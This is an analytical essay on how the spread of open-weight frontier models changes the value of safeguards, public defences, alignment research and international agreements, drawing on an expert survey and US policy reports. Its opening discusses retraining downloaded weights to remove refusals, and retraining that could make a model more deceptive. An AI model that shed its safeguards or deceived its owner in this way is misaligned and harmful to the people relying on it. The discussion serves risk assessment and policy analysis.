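Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it to follow different orders, and Guest and colleagues expected this to cost only hundreds of dollars for some models. Criminals have a reason to remove refusals this way. But hardly anyone wants a model that deceives its owner, so most people who retrain a model would have no reason to remove its protection against misalignment. Alignment work could therefore survive the release of weights better than safeguards against misuse.

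Ordinary retraining might still weaken a model's alignment by accident, just as distillation on harmless tasks weakened refusals. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers retrain a model for harmful purposes before releasing its weights, to see what a criminal could do with it. Developers could also retrain it on everyday business tasks and check whether it becomes more deceptive.

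## How the ranking changes with the assumptions

When capable models spread, some kinds of safety work become more valuable and others less, and these changes depend on more than the size of the risks. We can compare the value of each kind of work by multiplying the size of the risk by the share of it that one more unit of work removes. All the numbers below are invented. The evidence supports the direction of most of the changes, but not the amounts.

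Before frontier models spread, one country's labs are far ahead. Afterwards, labs in rival countries are a few months behind and publish their models' weights. The sizes are in points on an arbitrary scale.

| Work | Size of the risk it reduces | Share one unit removes | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at leading labs | Misuse, 10 → 30 | 20% → 4% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Public defences | Misuse, 10 → 30 | 3% → 5% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
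| Alignment research | Misalignment, 20 → 35 | 10% → 6% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Agreements between states | Structural risk, 15 → 30 | 2% → 5% | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The risk from misuse grows most in this example, because anyone can now download a capable model. But safeguards at the leading labs fall from joint first to last in the ranking, since attackers can use somebody else's model. Public defences, such as faster patching and stockpiled respirators, become five times as valuable, because they work whichever model the attacker used and are now needed against attackers whom the leading labs' safeguards would once have stopped.

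The case for ranking agreements higher is more doubtful. An agreement with a country that has no frontier models achieves little, so agreements become more useful when rivals have such models. But they may also become harder to reach if each government fears that a small concession will put it behind.

Alignment research stays narrowly first, because the risk of misalignment has grown slightly more than the research's effectiveness has fallen. This depends on at least some following labs using the results. If none do and the share drops to 1 per cent, the value of alignment research is 0.35, the lowest of the four, although misalignment is still the largest risk. The ranking of which work is most useful can therefore change even when every risk grows, and one more researcher may do the least good by working on the largest risk.

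### Four assumptions that decide the order

The values after the spread are close together. Any of the other three kinds of work would overtake alignment research if its share rose above 7 per cent, and alignment research would fall behind public defences and agreements if its own share dropped below about 4.3 per cent. Nobody can estimate these shares that precisely, so the ranking depends on a few broader assumptions.

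The ranking depends partly on how far other labs lag behind the leader. If they were two years behind instead of a few months, a leading lab's safeguards would keep a new capability from most criminals for much longer. If the longer lag reduced misuse from 30 to 20 and raised the safeguards' share from 4 per cent to 12, the value of safeguards would be 2.4 (12 per cent of 20), above the 2.1 for alignment research.

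The offence-defence balance mostly affects public defences. If defenders with good AI tools can fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, the share for defences might be 8 per cent, which would also give 2.4. If nobody can build a good defence against some attack, the share for defences against it is close to zero, and keeping the capability out of downloadable models matters much more. Hacking and biology may differ in this respect, so a single figure for misuse might not show how much defences would help with each.

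Alignment research is worth 2.1 if rivals adopt the leading lab's methods and 0.35 if they do not. Adoption matters less if more of the danger comes from the leading lab's own system. MIRI expects any superintelligence to be fatal whoever builds it, so it would put the share for alignment research near zero with or without adoption and look to an international halt instead.

### What 272 experts thought

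Expert surveys could help estimate the sizes in such a comparison. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, 79 per cent of whom completed every round.

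The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk but estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future and again for one in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

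Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the categories closest to misuse, misalignment and structural risk.

| Category in the study | Closest kind of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
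|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or misalignment | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Structural | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

These results give little support to any firm ranking by size. The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, includes the business-as-usual estimates for all the other categories in the table. When the experts could each name up to three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks was again the most common choice, but it got only 26.8 per cent.

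The probabilities may also alarm readers more than they should if those readers have extinction in mind, because a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths counted as catastrophic. One expert thought cyberattacks already cost more than $100 billion every year. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at something like 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. Only 4 per cent of the experts who gave an employer worked at frontier AI companies, and 8 per cent of those who gave a region were in Asia.

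Between the two scenarios, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by nearly 60 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for power centralisation. These falls are a poor substitute for the missing "share removed", because the experts could imagine whatever policies they liked, and nobody asked them which policies would work or how much effort they would take. Saeri and colleagues note that a large fall might mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or just that it started high.

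The scenarios also don't differ in who has frontier models. The spread of AI comes up only in some of the experts' written comments. One listed "open-model proliferation" among the reasons dangerous capabilities could outpace governance, and another thought containment would become "infeasible" once such capabilities had spread. A third expected cyberattackers and defenders to reach a rough balance if all sides had the same tools, but still expected very costly attacks to get through. One expert thought companies could fairly easily reduce racing among themselves, for example by insuring one another and setting minimum standards, but was "less certain about the situation at the international level".

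The study does not show how experts would rank the risks with and without rival frontier developers. Earlier surveys may not help much, since Saeri and colleagues found that few had systematically compared different AI risks. A new survey could ask the same experts to rank the risks in a world where every lab within two years of the frontier is American, and then in one where several countries are within six months of it. It would also need to ask how much particular kinds of work would help in each world. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical different mitigations are, and one survey could ask both questions.

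### Keeping a democratic lead

American policy proposals differ partly because their supporters make different assumptions about the spread of AI. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two futures. In one, the American government tightens chip controls and stops most distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese labs are only a few months behind or even level. Anthropic wants the government to aim for the first future with three policies:

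- close the loopholes that let Chinese labs use smuggled chips, rent restricted ones abroad, or get chipmaking equipment
- punish distillation and help American labs detect it
- promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic mainly fears that the Chinese government would use powerful AI for military advantage and for repression that no longer depends on human enforcers. It also argues that a close race would pressure labs to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks would go better if the United States were well ahead.

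This position assumes that the government can lengthen the lag and that the strongest system matters a great deal. Anthropic lists four areas of competition (model intelligence, use at home, sales abroad and political stability) and calls intelligence the most important. It expects an advantage in chips to compound, because a lab with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods, and use its own models to build their successors. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

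If Anthropic is right about the lag, defence would benefit greatly. A defence that takes 18 months to deploy leaves 13 months of exposure if the lag is 5 months, 6 months if it is 12, and none if it is 24. The race models also suggest that a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions.

So far, though, the lag has been hard to change. It was mostly four to eight months in 2026, with chip controls already in force, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after American labs had tightened their defences against distillation. Anthropic would reply that the controls leaked, which they did, and the effects of stricter ones might take years to show. Anthropic was less successful in predicting whether Chinese labs would release their weights. In May it thought they were moving away from open releases, but Z.ai and Moonshot have since published the two open-weight models most capable at hacking so far.

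A longer lead makes the world safer only if someone uses the extra time to improve safety. In Anthropic's preferred future, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the labs haven't used much of it to slow down. Amodei's later proposal to pace frontier development would use some of it. A large lead also increases the danger that one state or a few companies will dominate everyone else, and the Delphi experts rated concentration of power about as severe as competition.

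Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would weaken its competitors. It sells closed models, Chinese companies offer cheaper ones, and Anthropic says some of those companies have copied its models. This interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the claim that a 12-to-24-month lead is achievable against measurements by others.

Chinese policymakers may also care less about coming second in the race to build the strongest system. Congressional testimony in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) describes their goal as using AI throughout the economy, not reaching AGI. If so, a limit on the most advanced systems could be easier to negotiate than the race models suggest. However, policymakers' aims don't determine what DeepSeek or Moonshot will build. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for slightly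 weaker models by putting them to use faster.

### American open models, and a record of Chinese ones

*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggested in September that the American bet on frontier models could be losing to cheaper, open models. Congress also advanced a bill that month to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

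Two House committees went further on 20 November. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026) introduces their joint report on how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had asked, among other things, whether American companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, and they concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

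The report has 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where companies get their models, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the committees' chairmen also asked the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power and to use those developers' products.

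The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner worry mainly about dependence on Chinese AI. In 2012 another House committee warned about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee and its partner think AI could be harder to remove, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it, and put it into other products without saying where it came from. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post.

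Most of these proposals assume that the threat is a Chinese model used inside an American company. The model might leak data, favour its developer's interests, or fail in a way that ordinary tests miss. A bill of materials would help because a power company that knows it has such a model can replace it when researchers find a fault.

The proposals do much less about criminals, who won't obey a rule on federal contracts and can keep using GLM-5.3 even if a good American model appears. An American open model would add little danger if it were no better at hacking than the Chinese ones. If it were better, it would give every attacker a new tool, and Chinese labs could download it too, which would work against Anthropic's plan to lengthen the lag. The report's section on sharing threat information and strengthening defences is more relevant to misuse.

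The chairmen argue that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking. In their foreword's example, GLM-5.3 is five months behind Mythos Preview, so the lag has not collapsed. But their concern makes sense even if the lag isn't shrinking, because a model five months behind is dangerous once the frontier is dangerous.

A ban on Chinese models would also take useful tools from defenders such as Hugging Face, so it would be sensible to have a good substitute before imposing the ban. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Trump administration is considering a milder rule, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

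### The case for open models

Supporters of open weights agree with the committees that the United States should build more open models, but they emphasise competition and defence. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), more than 200 companies and other organisations say the government should give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

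The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company's staff. Closed models can also fail or be hacked without outsiders noticing. If most of the economy depends on a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

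These arguments assume that defenders gain at least as much as attackers from equal access. That is plausible for a company that can patch its own software, and Hugging Face's experience supports it. But the letter discusses only cyber defence, and biological defences take much longer to deploy. The case for openness is much stronger for a coding model trained without dangerous biology than for one that could help a novice make a pathogen.

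The signatories also have a lot to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers. DoorDash, one of the companies the House committees investigated for using Chinese models, also signed, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI signed even though it sells closed models, and less than four weeks later its president warned about open-weight models that were nearly state of the art at hacking. These positions are compatible if OpenAI supports open models in general but not the release of the most dangerous ones, though the letter doesn't make that distinction.

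*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, proposes a "safe harbor" for American open weights. In law, a safe harbor usually protects anyone who meets set conditions from liability. Its effect on safety would depend on those conditions. If they included filtering dangerous biology out of the training data and testing the model after removing its refusals, developers would have a reason to do both. Without such conditions, the protection could encourage developers to release models that nobody had checked.

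MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new models for apparently exempting open-weight models, both Chinese and American. Little is public about the review. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a mistaken release is harder to undo when the weights are public. Foreign labs might ignore a voluntary American review, but testers can examine their models as soon as the weights are released, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Testers could examine American open models before release, when developers can still decide to withhold the weights.
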